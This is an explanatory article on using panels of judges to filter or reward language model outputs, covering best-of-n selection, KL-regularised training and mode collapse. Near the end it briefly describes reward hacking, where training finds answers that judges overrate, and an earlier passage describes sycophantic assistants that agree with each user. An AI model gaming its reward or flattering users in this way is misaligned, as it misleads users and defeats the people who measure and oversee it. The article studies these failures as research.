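# Consensus filtering by several judges and the variety of language model outputs

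## What is consensus filtering, and what would count as making a model blander?

Language models draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a different answer each time someone asks it. Developers often sample several answers and choose among them with a consensus filter, which is any rule that keeps, rewards or trains on answers because several judges agree that they are good. A judge is a person or a model that scores or compares answers, and a panel is a group of judges whose scores on the same answer feed into one decision. Several judges may catch a mistake that one would miss. The worry is that agreement also favours safe, familiar answers, so that enough filtering makes a model blander, meaning less varied, less likely to express minority views, and overconfident.

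### One prompt, from sampling to training

For a prompt such as "What is a good Mother's Day gift?", the developer first samples a candidate pool, the set of answers from which the judges will select. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that successful set-ups sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, commonly at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. In this example, three judges score each of four invented answers out of ten. Some judges are general chat models working from written grading instructions, and others are reward models, which are trained to output a number.

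| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.7 |
| A handwritten letter | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 |
| A pottery lesson | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Ideas for Father's Day | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

An aggregation rule then combines the three scores into one decision. If the rule takes the mean, flowers win, although no judge put them first. If it takes a majority vote over first choices, the letter wins. The answer about the wrong holiday loses under either rule. Choosing a compromise, choosing the majority's favourite and removing a wrong answer are different effects, and only removing the wrong answer is clearly an improvement.

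In best-of-n sampling, the highest-scoring answer goes to the user, and Lambert stresses that the model itself doesn't change. Developers who want to change the model can train it in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the selected answers word by word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers and widens the gap between their probabilities relative to a frozen copy of the model. Often both probabilities fall, but the rejected answer's falls further.

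Reinforcement learning works from the scores themselves. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common variant, the model learns from how each answer compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down. With the mean scores above, flowers get +0.8, the letter +0.7, the pottery lesson +0.1 and the Father's Day answer −1.7. The same panel can narrow a model by different amounts, depending on the training method. Fine-tuning on the top answer discards the letter and the pottery lesson, and DPO on the best and worst answers doesn't use them either. GRPO gives both a small push upwards, and its largest push by far is downwards, on the mistaken Father's Day answer.

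### Why developers use panels

The usual reference for panels of model judges is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the company Cohere. They wanted an alternative to having GPT-4 grade everything, because it was expensive and models tend to favour their own outputs. They credit Li and colleagues with an earlier scheme that used several judges. Their panel consisted of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They combined the models' judgements by vote on right-or-wrong questions and by averaging the scores on five-point ratings.

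The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. On the question-answering dataset Natural Questions, the panel's Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. On HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, the panel scored 0.867 and GPT-4 scored 0.830, though Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. Running all three small models cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from the prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its Natural Questions score to 0.725.

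These results are good evidence for panels on tasks like the question-answering tests, where judges decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer they were given. When judges disagree about that, at least one of them is wrong, and pooling their votes removes error. Verga and colleagues also tested the panel on open-ended chat, but there they measured how well it reproduced the public's ranking of whole models, which reveals little about how it treats a single unusual answer. They proposed the panel for evaluating models, which is a different job from choosing what a model learns from.

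Developers have since given panels that job too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a common strategy of keeping a training example only when enough judges agree. For the safety classifier *ExpGuard* (2026), developers kept an example only if at least two of three models put it in the same harm category, which removed 1,267 of 26,460 examples. In a more recent case, closer to the Mother's Day example, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) trained a small model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with several model judges scoring each answer against a written rubric. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best individual judge. Giving more weight to confident judges, and dropping answers on which the judges disagreed strongly, beat every individual judge on both benchmarks.

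There is a statistical reason to expect some benefit from consensus filtering. A model judge gives somewhat different scores when asked twice, and averaging reduces that variation. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, combined repeated scoring with task-specific criteria and raised judge accuracy on a standard test by 13.5 percentage points, to as much as 85.8%. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from one score to the next, so it can't remove a bias that every judge shares. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while model feedback has little noise and a lot of bias.

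Disagreement between judges is sometimes a defect in the measurement, as all of this assumes, but it can also reflect a difference in taste, since Judge 3 may simply like pottery. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) objects to preference training for this reason, arguing that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise when it is signal.

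### What "blander" could mean, and how to measure it

The everyday word covers at least three losses, and a model can suffer one without the others.

One is a loss of variety. Researchers speak of homogenization when answers become alike, and of mode collapse when a model's probability gathers on a few kinds of answer although many are acceptable. Usage is loose, as Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, complains, and it helps to separate wording from meaning, because a model can use a wide vocabulary to say one thing over and over. Measures of semantic diversity, variety in meaning, usually start from embeddings: lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest is the mean pairwise distance between the embeddings $e_i$ of $n$ answers:

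$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Friedman and Dieng's alternative, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), is easier to interpret. It takes the table of similarities between all the answers, scales it so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, and computes

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct answers, which is 1 when all $n$ answers are identical and $n$ when they have nothing in common. A score of 4 means the set is as varied as four completely dissimilar answers.

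A model can also become blander by losing minority views, which are positions or tastes held by a smaller but real share of people. This loss can be measured by coverage, the number of reasonable viewpoints on a question that appear in the model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest listing the reasonable viewpoints by surveying people, grouping their responses, and setting a minimum level of support for a view to count as reasonable. Someone has to choose that minimum, and the choice determines which minority views can be counted.

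The remaining loss is calibration, and the word has two senses. For questions with a right answer, it is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often the model is right. The standard error measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

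A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of its answers on a hundred questions and gets 70 right has a calibration error of 0.2. For questions of opinion, calibration is how closely the model's probabilities match the split in people's answers.

A small calculation shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose 70% of people hold view A and 30% hold view B, the two views have nothing in common, and someone samples ten answers from a model.

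| Answers for A and B | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Views covered | Gap from the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 of 2 | 30 points |
| 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 2 of 2 | 20 points |
| 7 and 3 | 0.47 | 1.8 | 2 of 2 | 0 points |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 2 of 2 | 20 points |

The even split is the most varied set, but it misrepresents the population's 7–3 split as badly as a 9–1 split does. Coverage barely changes when the split moves from 7–3 to 9–1, even though view B loses two thirds of its share. Coverage also depends on chance, so a model that produces view B 10% of the time will omit it from about 35% of ten-sample sets.

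### When sameness is what people want

Whether any of these numbers is good or bad depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort prompts into eight types by what a user would count as a real difference between two answers. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so any variety in the answer is error, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. A model asked how many divisors 196 has may vary its method but should always reach the same number. A riddle can differ in every creative element, and the Mother's Day question, one of their examples, invites different views.

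In a small study, 22 people judged whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that mattered. Embedding distance correlated with the majority verdict at 0.78 and vocabulary measures at 0.63, while model judges that knew the type of task reached between 0.90 and 0.94. On questions with a single right answer, the correlation for embedding distance dropped to 0.43. The breakdown by task type is rough because each type had only fifteen pairs, but it is still a reason for some caution about the many experiments that measure variety with embeddings alone.

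Jain and colleagues also found that adding variety indiscriminately does harm. Raising the temperature, or just asking for diverse answers, produced an average of about two different answers to questions that have exactly one. The familiar trade-off between variety and quality also depended heavily on how they measured each. When they measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality by a reward model, more variety appeared to mean lower quality. With measures suited to each task, the trade-off nearly vanished, though it stayed more noticeable for open-weight models. A consensus filter that makes a model repeat itself on arithmetic is working as intended, but the same drop in variety on stories would be a loss.

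### Within one prompt, across prompts, across users

Variety can also be measured either within a prompt or across prompts. Asking the Mother's Day question a hundred times measures variety within a prompt. Asking a hundred different questions measures variety across prompts, and a model with one fixed answer to each would still look varied in the pooled results. Selection can reduce either kind. Keeping only the best answer to each prompt removes the variety within it. Keeping the highest scores overall can remove whole prompts. In a worked example by Lambert with five prompts and four answers to each, the top five scores include two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scored only 0.6.

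Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that an assistant which agrees with whatever each user already believes will produce a wide spread of opinions overall, although each user hears only their own. Any measure that pools answers over all conversations would score such an assistant as diverse.

### Three kinds of pluralism

What should a model do, then, when reasonable people disagree? Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three standards, and the field still uses them.

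Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Coverage is the natural measure. A model could meet this standard by giving the same long answer every time, with a Vendi score of 1, as long as that answer included every reasonable view. The danger is false balance, where a fringe position gets as much space as a well-supported one.

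A steerable model can faithfully answer from a perspective, such as that of a religious tradition or a school of political thought, when someone asks for it. To test this, evaluators name a perspective and check whether the answer reflects it. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and a crudely defined perspective leads to stereotyped answers.

A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. This is what calibration means for opinions, and researchers test it by comparing a model's answers with survey results. The standard suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but for a general chatbot it is unclear which population to match. A chatbot that met the standard would also express popular but harmful opinions as often as the population does.

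A consensus filter can affect how a model does on these three standards differently. A model that recommends flowers every time after training fails the distributional standard. It also fails the Overton standard unless its answer mentions the alternatives. But it may still be steerable, and suggest the pottery lesson to anyone who asks for something unusual.

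## Does picking the best of several answers reduce variety, even with one judge?

Best-of-n sampling can make a model's answers much less varied even with a single judge. It can also leave the mix of answers unchanged or make it more varied. The result depends on how many answers the judge chooses from and which kinds the judge prefers.

### How selection changes an answer's chances

Suppose a model draws $n$ answers to a prompt independently. For any possible answer $y$, let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The top score in the pool is no higher than $y$'s with probability $F(y)^n$, because all $n$ draws have to meet that condition. It is strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the chance that $y$ wins:

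$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for any judge that never gives two different answers the same score.

Any particular long answer $y$ is very unlikely to appear, which simplifies the formula. If a fraction $u$ of the model's answers score below $y$, selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by about $n u^{n-1}$. With $n=4$, the top answer becomes four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 25th percentile a sixteenth as likely. With $n=16$, the median answer becomes about one two-thousandth as likely, and only answers above roughly the 83rd percentile become more likely.

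This rule uses only an answer's rank, so the margin by which it wins makes no difference. Best-of-4 can make an answer at most four times as likely, but it can make a low-ranked answer thousands of times rarer, with no fixed limit.

Researchers usually summarise the overall change as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised their probability. That factor is $n u^{n-1}$, and $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ among selected answers, so the divergence is

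$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats at $n=4$ and 1.84 nats at $n=16$ (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Selection therefore typically makes the winning answer about 1.9 times as likely at $n=4$ and about 6.3 times at $n=16$.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It is exact only when ties are impossible, including ties that arise because the model draws the same answer twice. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the judge prefers 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the model's most likely answer, so the formula is close to exact for paragraphs but could be badly off for one-word answers like "flowers".

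The formula depends only on $n$, not on the judge, so two judges with opposite tastes produce the same 0.64 nats at $n=4$. A program that turned the letters of each answer into an arbitrary number and picked the largest would produce the same divergence, although it would favour no kind of answer. The divergence measures how much probability has moved between individual texts, but not whether it moved from dissenting answers to conventional ones or the other way round.

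### Sixty conventional, thirty unusual, ten dissenting

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a question are conventional, 30% are unusual and 10% dissent from the usual view. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the kind of answer, the winner is conventional 60% of the time, whatever $n$ is. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that when scores are unrelated to correctness, best-of-n is right exactly as often as a single draw.

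Suppose that conventional answers always score highest. Another kind can win only if all four draws come from the other 40%, which happens with probability $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. If dissenting answers always score highest, they win whenever at least one of the four draws is dissenting, so their share is $1-0.9^4$, or 34.4%. The table assumes that the judge is indifferent between the two kinds it doesn't favour. The last column shows the Vendi score that the mix would have if answers of the same kind were identical and different kinds had nothing in common.

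| Kind the judge favours | n | Conventional | Unusual | Dissenting | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Conventional | 4 | 97.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| Conventional | 16 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1.0 |
| Dissenting | 4 | 43.7% | 21.9% | 34.4% | 2.9 |
| Dissenting | 16 | 12.4% | 6.2% | 81.5% | 1.8 |

A judge that prefers dissenting answers increases variety at $n=4$, because dissent is the rarest kind of answer and the judge's choices make it nearly as common as the others. At $n=16$ this effect goes too far, and dissenting answers dominate. Any consistent preference for one kind of answer will reduce variety once $n$ is large enough, but a preference for the model's most common kind reduces it from the start.

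If the last 10% were mistakes instead of dissent, the same arithmetic would cut them to 0.6%, and that would be the intended result.

### Which kinds do real judges prefer?

Some evidence suggests that judges favour conventional answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text even when something less familiar is just as good. They call this typicality bias. It fits older findings in psychology, including that people come to like things merely through exposure to them and that they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

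Their model of a judge's score adds a bonus for typicality to an answer's true quality:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, assigns to the answer. This probability serves as a measure of how ordinary the text is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more ordinary of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

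To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the more typical answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47, so an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other was rated higher about 59% of the time.

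This is a real but moderate effect, and some of it may not be bias. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation, and a clear, well-organised answer is probably also easier for a base model to predict. The same problem weakens a second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, which didn't match pairs for quality at all. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of those datasets, and the figure there was 58% to 60%, so human raters aren't the only judges who tend to prefer the more predictable answer.

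A bias of this size would narrow the 60/30/10 mix only slightly. If each conventional answer in the pool is 1.45 times as likely to win as each of the others, the conventional share rises from 60% to about 67% at $n=4$ and 68% at $n=16$. But those odds describe human raters, who are inconsistent. A reward model trained on their choices gives the same answer the same score every time, and it can learn their average bias without their inconsistency. When the answers are otherwise equally good, even a tiny bonus for typicality then ensures that a conventional answer wins whenever the pool contains one, because best-of-n depends only on rank. The conventional share goes back up to 97.4% at $n=4$. Typicality bias therefore reduces variety most when it breaks ties, on tasks such as stories, jokes and gift ideas, where many answers are about equally good.

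### What direct measurements of best-of-n show

Direct measurements of variety under best-of-n are scarce, and those that exist don't settle much.

Rakhsha and colleagues measured how often best-of-64 gives the right final answer to 500 mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B and the reward model ArmoRM. On about 175 of the questions, its chance of being right was between 10% and 90%. On one question that the model got right 30% of the time unaided, selection helped, but the success rate stayed below 80% even with very large pools. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped, so a wrong answer sometimes scored highest. Picking from a large pool therefore doesn't always produce the same answer. This variety is unwanted on a mathematics question, but a similar overlap between the scores of conventional and unusual answers would preserve variety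 on a creative one.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured whether best-of-n selection with a reward model reduces variety in vocabulary. They used this selection to counter the effects of watermarking, which plants a statistical signal in generated text so that software can identify it as machine-made. They had found that watermarking could make models less truthful or less safe. They compared single samples with best-of-2 on the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was about 3% higher for best-of-2 under both of the watermarking schemes they tried. With Phi-3-mini, it was 4% to 6% lower. They concluded that selection doesn't systematically reduce variety.

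That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test pooled the answers to all the prompts, which can hide a loss of variety within each one. The ratio counts words rather than ideas, and it tends to fall as texts get longer, which matters if the reward model gives long answers higher scores. Selection is also weak at $n=2$, where the formula gives a divergence of only 0.19 nats, so any effect would be hard to detect. Every answer in the comparison carried a watermark, which itself interferes with word choice.

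Verma and colleagues accept that best-of-n reduces variety within a prompt, but argue that users experience variety across prompts instead. That is roughly right for one person asking many different questions, but wrong for a person who asks for ten gift ideas one at a time, or for a thousand people who all ask the Mother's Day question. A better test would run best-of-n many times on the same open-ended prompt, at several values of $n$, and count the different kinds of answer.

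### What training aims at

When developers train a model on a judge's scores instead of only using them to pick answers, the effect on variety depends on the distribution of answers that the training would reach if it worked perfectly. That distribution differs sharply between training methods.

The gentlest is fine-tuning on every answer that passes a filter. Its target is the original distribution with the failures removed:

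$$p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,v(y)$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the model before training. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, recommend this target for training models to reason. Among all distributions that never fail the filter, it is the closest to the original model, and the answers that pass keep their relative probabilities. If all three kinds in the example pass at the same rate, the mix stays at 60/30/10. If 90% of conventional answers pass, 60% of unusual ones and 30% of dissenting ones, it becomes 72/24/4. A biased filter still does harm, but it can't turn a slight preference into a rout. Fine-tuning on only the top answer from each pool is much harsher, since it makes the best-of-n distribution the target.

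Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, meaning the judge's score, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence multiplied by a number $\beta$ that the developer chooses. This objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Because the reward is in an exponent, small differences in reward can become enormous differences in probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give an example with $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, that answer ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

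To compute the effect on the 60/30/10 mix, suppose the judge scores one kind of answer 0.80, unusual answers 0.78 and the remaining kind 0.76, differences few people would call meaningful. Each cell gives the shares of conventional, unusual and dissenting answers, in that order.

| β | Conventional answers get 0.80 | Dissenting answers get 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 / 27 / 7 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
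| 0.01 | 93 / 6 / 0.3 | 7 / 27 / 66 |
| 0.001 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At $\beta=0.001$, the judge's favourite ends up making up all of the answers, even if it started as only 10% of them. Best-of-4 could raise it from 10% to at most 40%. Current practice is closer to the bottom of the table. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, developers now tend to use a small fixed $\beta$, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty.

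Typicality bias makes this worse. With the biased score in the optimum, the target among equally good answers becomes the original distribution raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which widens the lead of answers that were already more likely. If three equally good answers start at 60%, 30% and 10%, a power of 2 turns them into 78%, 20% and 2%. The measured $\alpha$ of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers 200 tokens long, the corrected power is only about 1.03 at $\beta=0.1$, but it reaches 3.9 at $\beta=0.001$.

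*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the original model could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer that is $10^{43}$ times rarer than its rival still meets that condition, so the proof does not contradict the results above. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description, in which maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes that pressure, so it needs careful tuning.

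When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the optimum looks much safer for variety. Passing answers earn equal rewards, so they keep their original proportions, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the optimum approaches the filtered distribution that Kruszewski and colleagues recommend. Yet models trained this way still lose variety. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to reply with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured at the start. The optimum doesn't account for such a complete collapse unless that initial preference was already extreme.

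Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches its target. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises the reverse KL divergence from the target, which heavily penalises giving answers the target excludes but hardly penalises omitting answers it includes. It also learns from the model's current answers, so it can't reinforce an answer the model has stopped giving. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model instead minimises the forward KL divergence, which penalises omissions. In their theorem-proving experiments in the proof checker Lean, methods closer to forward KL were the best at finding at least one valid proof in 256 attempts, though their success rate on a single attempt was somewhat lower.

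GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than $\beta$ and the size of the reward differences, while *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternative divergences as a solution. These papers disagree less than they seem to, because GX-Chen and colleagues reversed the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version, whereas Kruszewski and colleagues changed how training measures the distance to a fixed target. Reversing the penalty changes the target, and the new target can be just as narrow.

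In practice, training usually stops well short of the optimum, and variety can fall much less than the exponential implies. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real chat prompts, with a reward model as the only judge, and tested it on creative questions. After GRPO, the model's semantic diversity was about an eighth lower, at 0.193 compared with 0.220 before. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error, and the variety of its wording increased.

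## What changes when several judges choose instead of one?

When several judges choose, the outcome depends on their tastes and on the rule for combining their scores. The same judges with the same scores can choose a compromise, the majority's favourite or, under one rule, sometimes the minority's favourite.

### Seven rules, one set of scores

Suppose five judges each score answers A, B and C out of ten. All five give C a 7. Three judges give A a 10 and B a 2, while the other two give A a 2 and B a 10.

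| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 5.2 | 7.0 | C |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2 | 7 | C |
| Mean minus a tenth of the variance | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 | C |
| Unanimity, with a pass mark of 6 | 3 of 5 accept | 2 of 5 accept | 5 of 5 accept | C |
| Median | 10 | 2 | 7 | A |
| Majority vote on each pair | beats B and C | beats neither | beats B | A |
| One judge drawn at random | 60% | 40% | 0% | A or B |

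C wins under the mean by only 0.2 points. If all five judges had given it a 6, A would have won, because the mean depends only on the total score, not on agreement. Choosing by the lowest score favours agreement, and C would win under that rule even if every judge gave it a 3. The variance penalty falls between the two, as C would need a unanimous score of about 5.3 to win.

The median and the majority vote ignore how strongly the two dissenters dislike A, so A would still win even if both gave it zero. If the same three judges side against the same two on every prompt, the majority's favourite wins every time.

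Only the random-judge rule ever chooses B, but it lowers the judges' average score for the chosen answer from 7.0 with C to about 6.2. It also gives little protection against mistakes, because a wrong answer that fools one judge and scores 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 could win up to a fifth of the time. That answer loses to C under all six other rules. These include the median and the majority vote, so a panel can protect against one judge's error without using a rule that favours compromise.

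The choice between mean and median affects the scores of real panels. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models conduct legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores so that two judges can overrule one who is unusually strict or lenient. It also compares the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two criteria that depend most on case-specific professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. For example, when the judges give 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a score no judge gave.

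### More judges, same pass mark

Many filters keep every answer that passes, without ranking them. Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of conventional and unusual answers, each judge accepts 95% of the conventional ones and 75% of the unusual ones, and the judges decide independently. If all $k$ judges must accept an answer, a conventional one survives with probability $0.95^k$ and an unusual one with probability $0.75^k$.

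| Rule | Conventional answers that pass | Unusual answers that pass | Unusual share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 95% | 75% | 44% |
| Five judges, unanimous | 77% | 24% | 23% |
| Nine judges, unanimous | 63% | 8% | 11% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 90% | 47% |
| Majority of nine | almost 100% | 95% | 49% |

Each of these judges accepts three quarters of unusual answers, but nine judges who must all agree reject more than nine tenths of them. Each extra judge may reject an answer that the others accepted, and reduces the ratio of unusual to conventional answers among those accepted by about a fifth.

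Majority voting has the opposite effect here, because most judges accept any given unusual answer and outvote the few who don't. More generally, majority voting pushes acceptance rates away from one half. A rate of 75% rises to 90% with five judges, but a rate of 40%, which means most judges reject the answer, falls to 32% with five judges and 27% with nine.

This arithmetic comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund explain that a large majority is virtually certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and virtually certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time. They add that a 60–40 vote implies an average competence of either 0.6 or 0.4, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

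The same calculation applies to taste. If 60% of possible judges like an answer, a majority of 101 judges drawn at random will accept it about 98% of the time. If only 40% like it, a majority will accept it about 2% of the time. This effect corrects errors when competent judges assess a factual question, but on a question of taste it turns a 60–40 split among judges into the same verdict from nearly every panel, although the 40% made no mistake.

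Real panels fall short of these extremes. *Jury theorems* concludes that under more realistic premises, the promise of near-certainty fails in almost all real applications. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) documents that model judges also make many of the same errors. The more their decisions coincide, the closer every row of the table gets to the one-judge row.

### What panels gain

The mathematical argument for using several judges is that averaging their scores reduces the effect of individual errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models whose scores equal the true reward plus errors that average out to zero. It shows by proof that a model optimised for the mean of $n$ such judges approaches the quality it would reach with the true reward. The gap shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times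 as many judges halve it. Averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share. If the judges differ in taste rather than accuracy, averaging converges on their average taste, because it smooths out differences in taste in the same way as errors.

Panels can also let in answers that a single judge would have blocked. A judge biased against poems will reject every poem when it decides alone, but four judges without that bias can outvote it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models on individual points in an answer to reduce the effect of any one model's peculiar strictness. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 88.9% of the verdicts, and the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cast the deciding vote on the rest.

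How much a strict judge matters depends on how the panel combines its scores. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score which is always wrong by the same amount still ranks answers correctly. So if the panel averages its scores, a judge who takes three points off every answer doesn't change which one wins. If the panel uses each answer's lowest score instead, that judge decides almost every case alone.

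Unanimity gives the most reliable verdicts but leaves many cases undecided. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents act in risky situations, all five model judges agreed on 86 of 243 cases and were right on 84 of them. On the 140 cases that a majority decided, the judges were individually right only 44% to 61% of the time. *AURA-Eval* attributes the reliability to requiring the judges to agree. But each judge was also individually right on those 84 cases, so agreement seems to have selected the easy cases without making any judge more accurate. A developer who trained only on the unanimous cases would discard almost two thirds of the data, including nearly all the difficult cases.

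A majority can also overrule the one judge who is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests whether model judges recognise that the evidence for a claim conflicts. In almost half of the cases where a panel of three wrongly committed to one side, one judge had answered "conflicting" and been outvoted. A rule that let any judge block a commitment caught 89% of the conflicting claims, but it lowered accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted from 78% to 67%. This veto helps a dissenter who wants to hold back, but not one who wants to let an unusual answer in. Under a unanimity filter, any other judge can veto that answer.

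### Penalties for disagreement

Developers of reward models have a good reason to distrust answers that divide a panel. Optimisation finds answers that a judge overrates, because it selects for high scores whether or not they are deserved. This problem is called reward hacking. If only one of several reward models overrates an answer, their disagreement can expose the error.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two rules that use this signal (an ensemble is a panel of reward models). Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

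$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, and five much smaller judges were trained on its preferences. In one version, 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between people. The judges then selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, the ensembles beat the average single judge by up to about 75%. When the judges' scores were averaged, however, the true quality of the winner eventually began to fall as the pool grew, which didn't happen under the two cautious rules.

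During reinforcement learning with flipped labels, the variance between the five judges' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the model trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the model to answers that the judges scored similarly.

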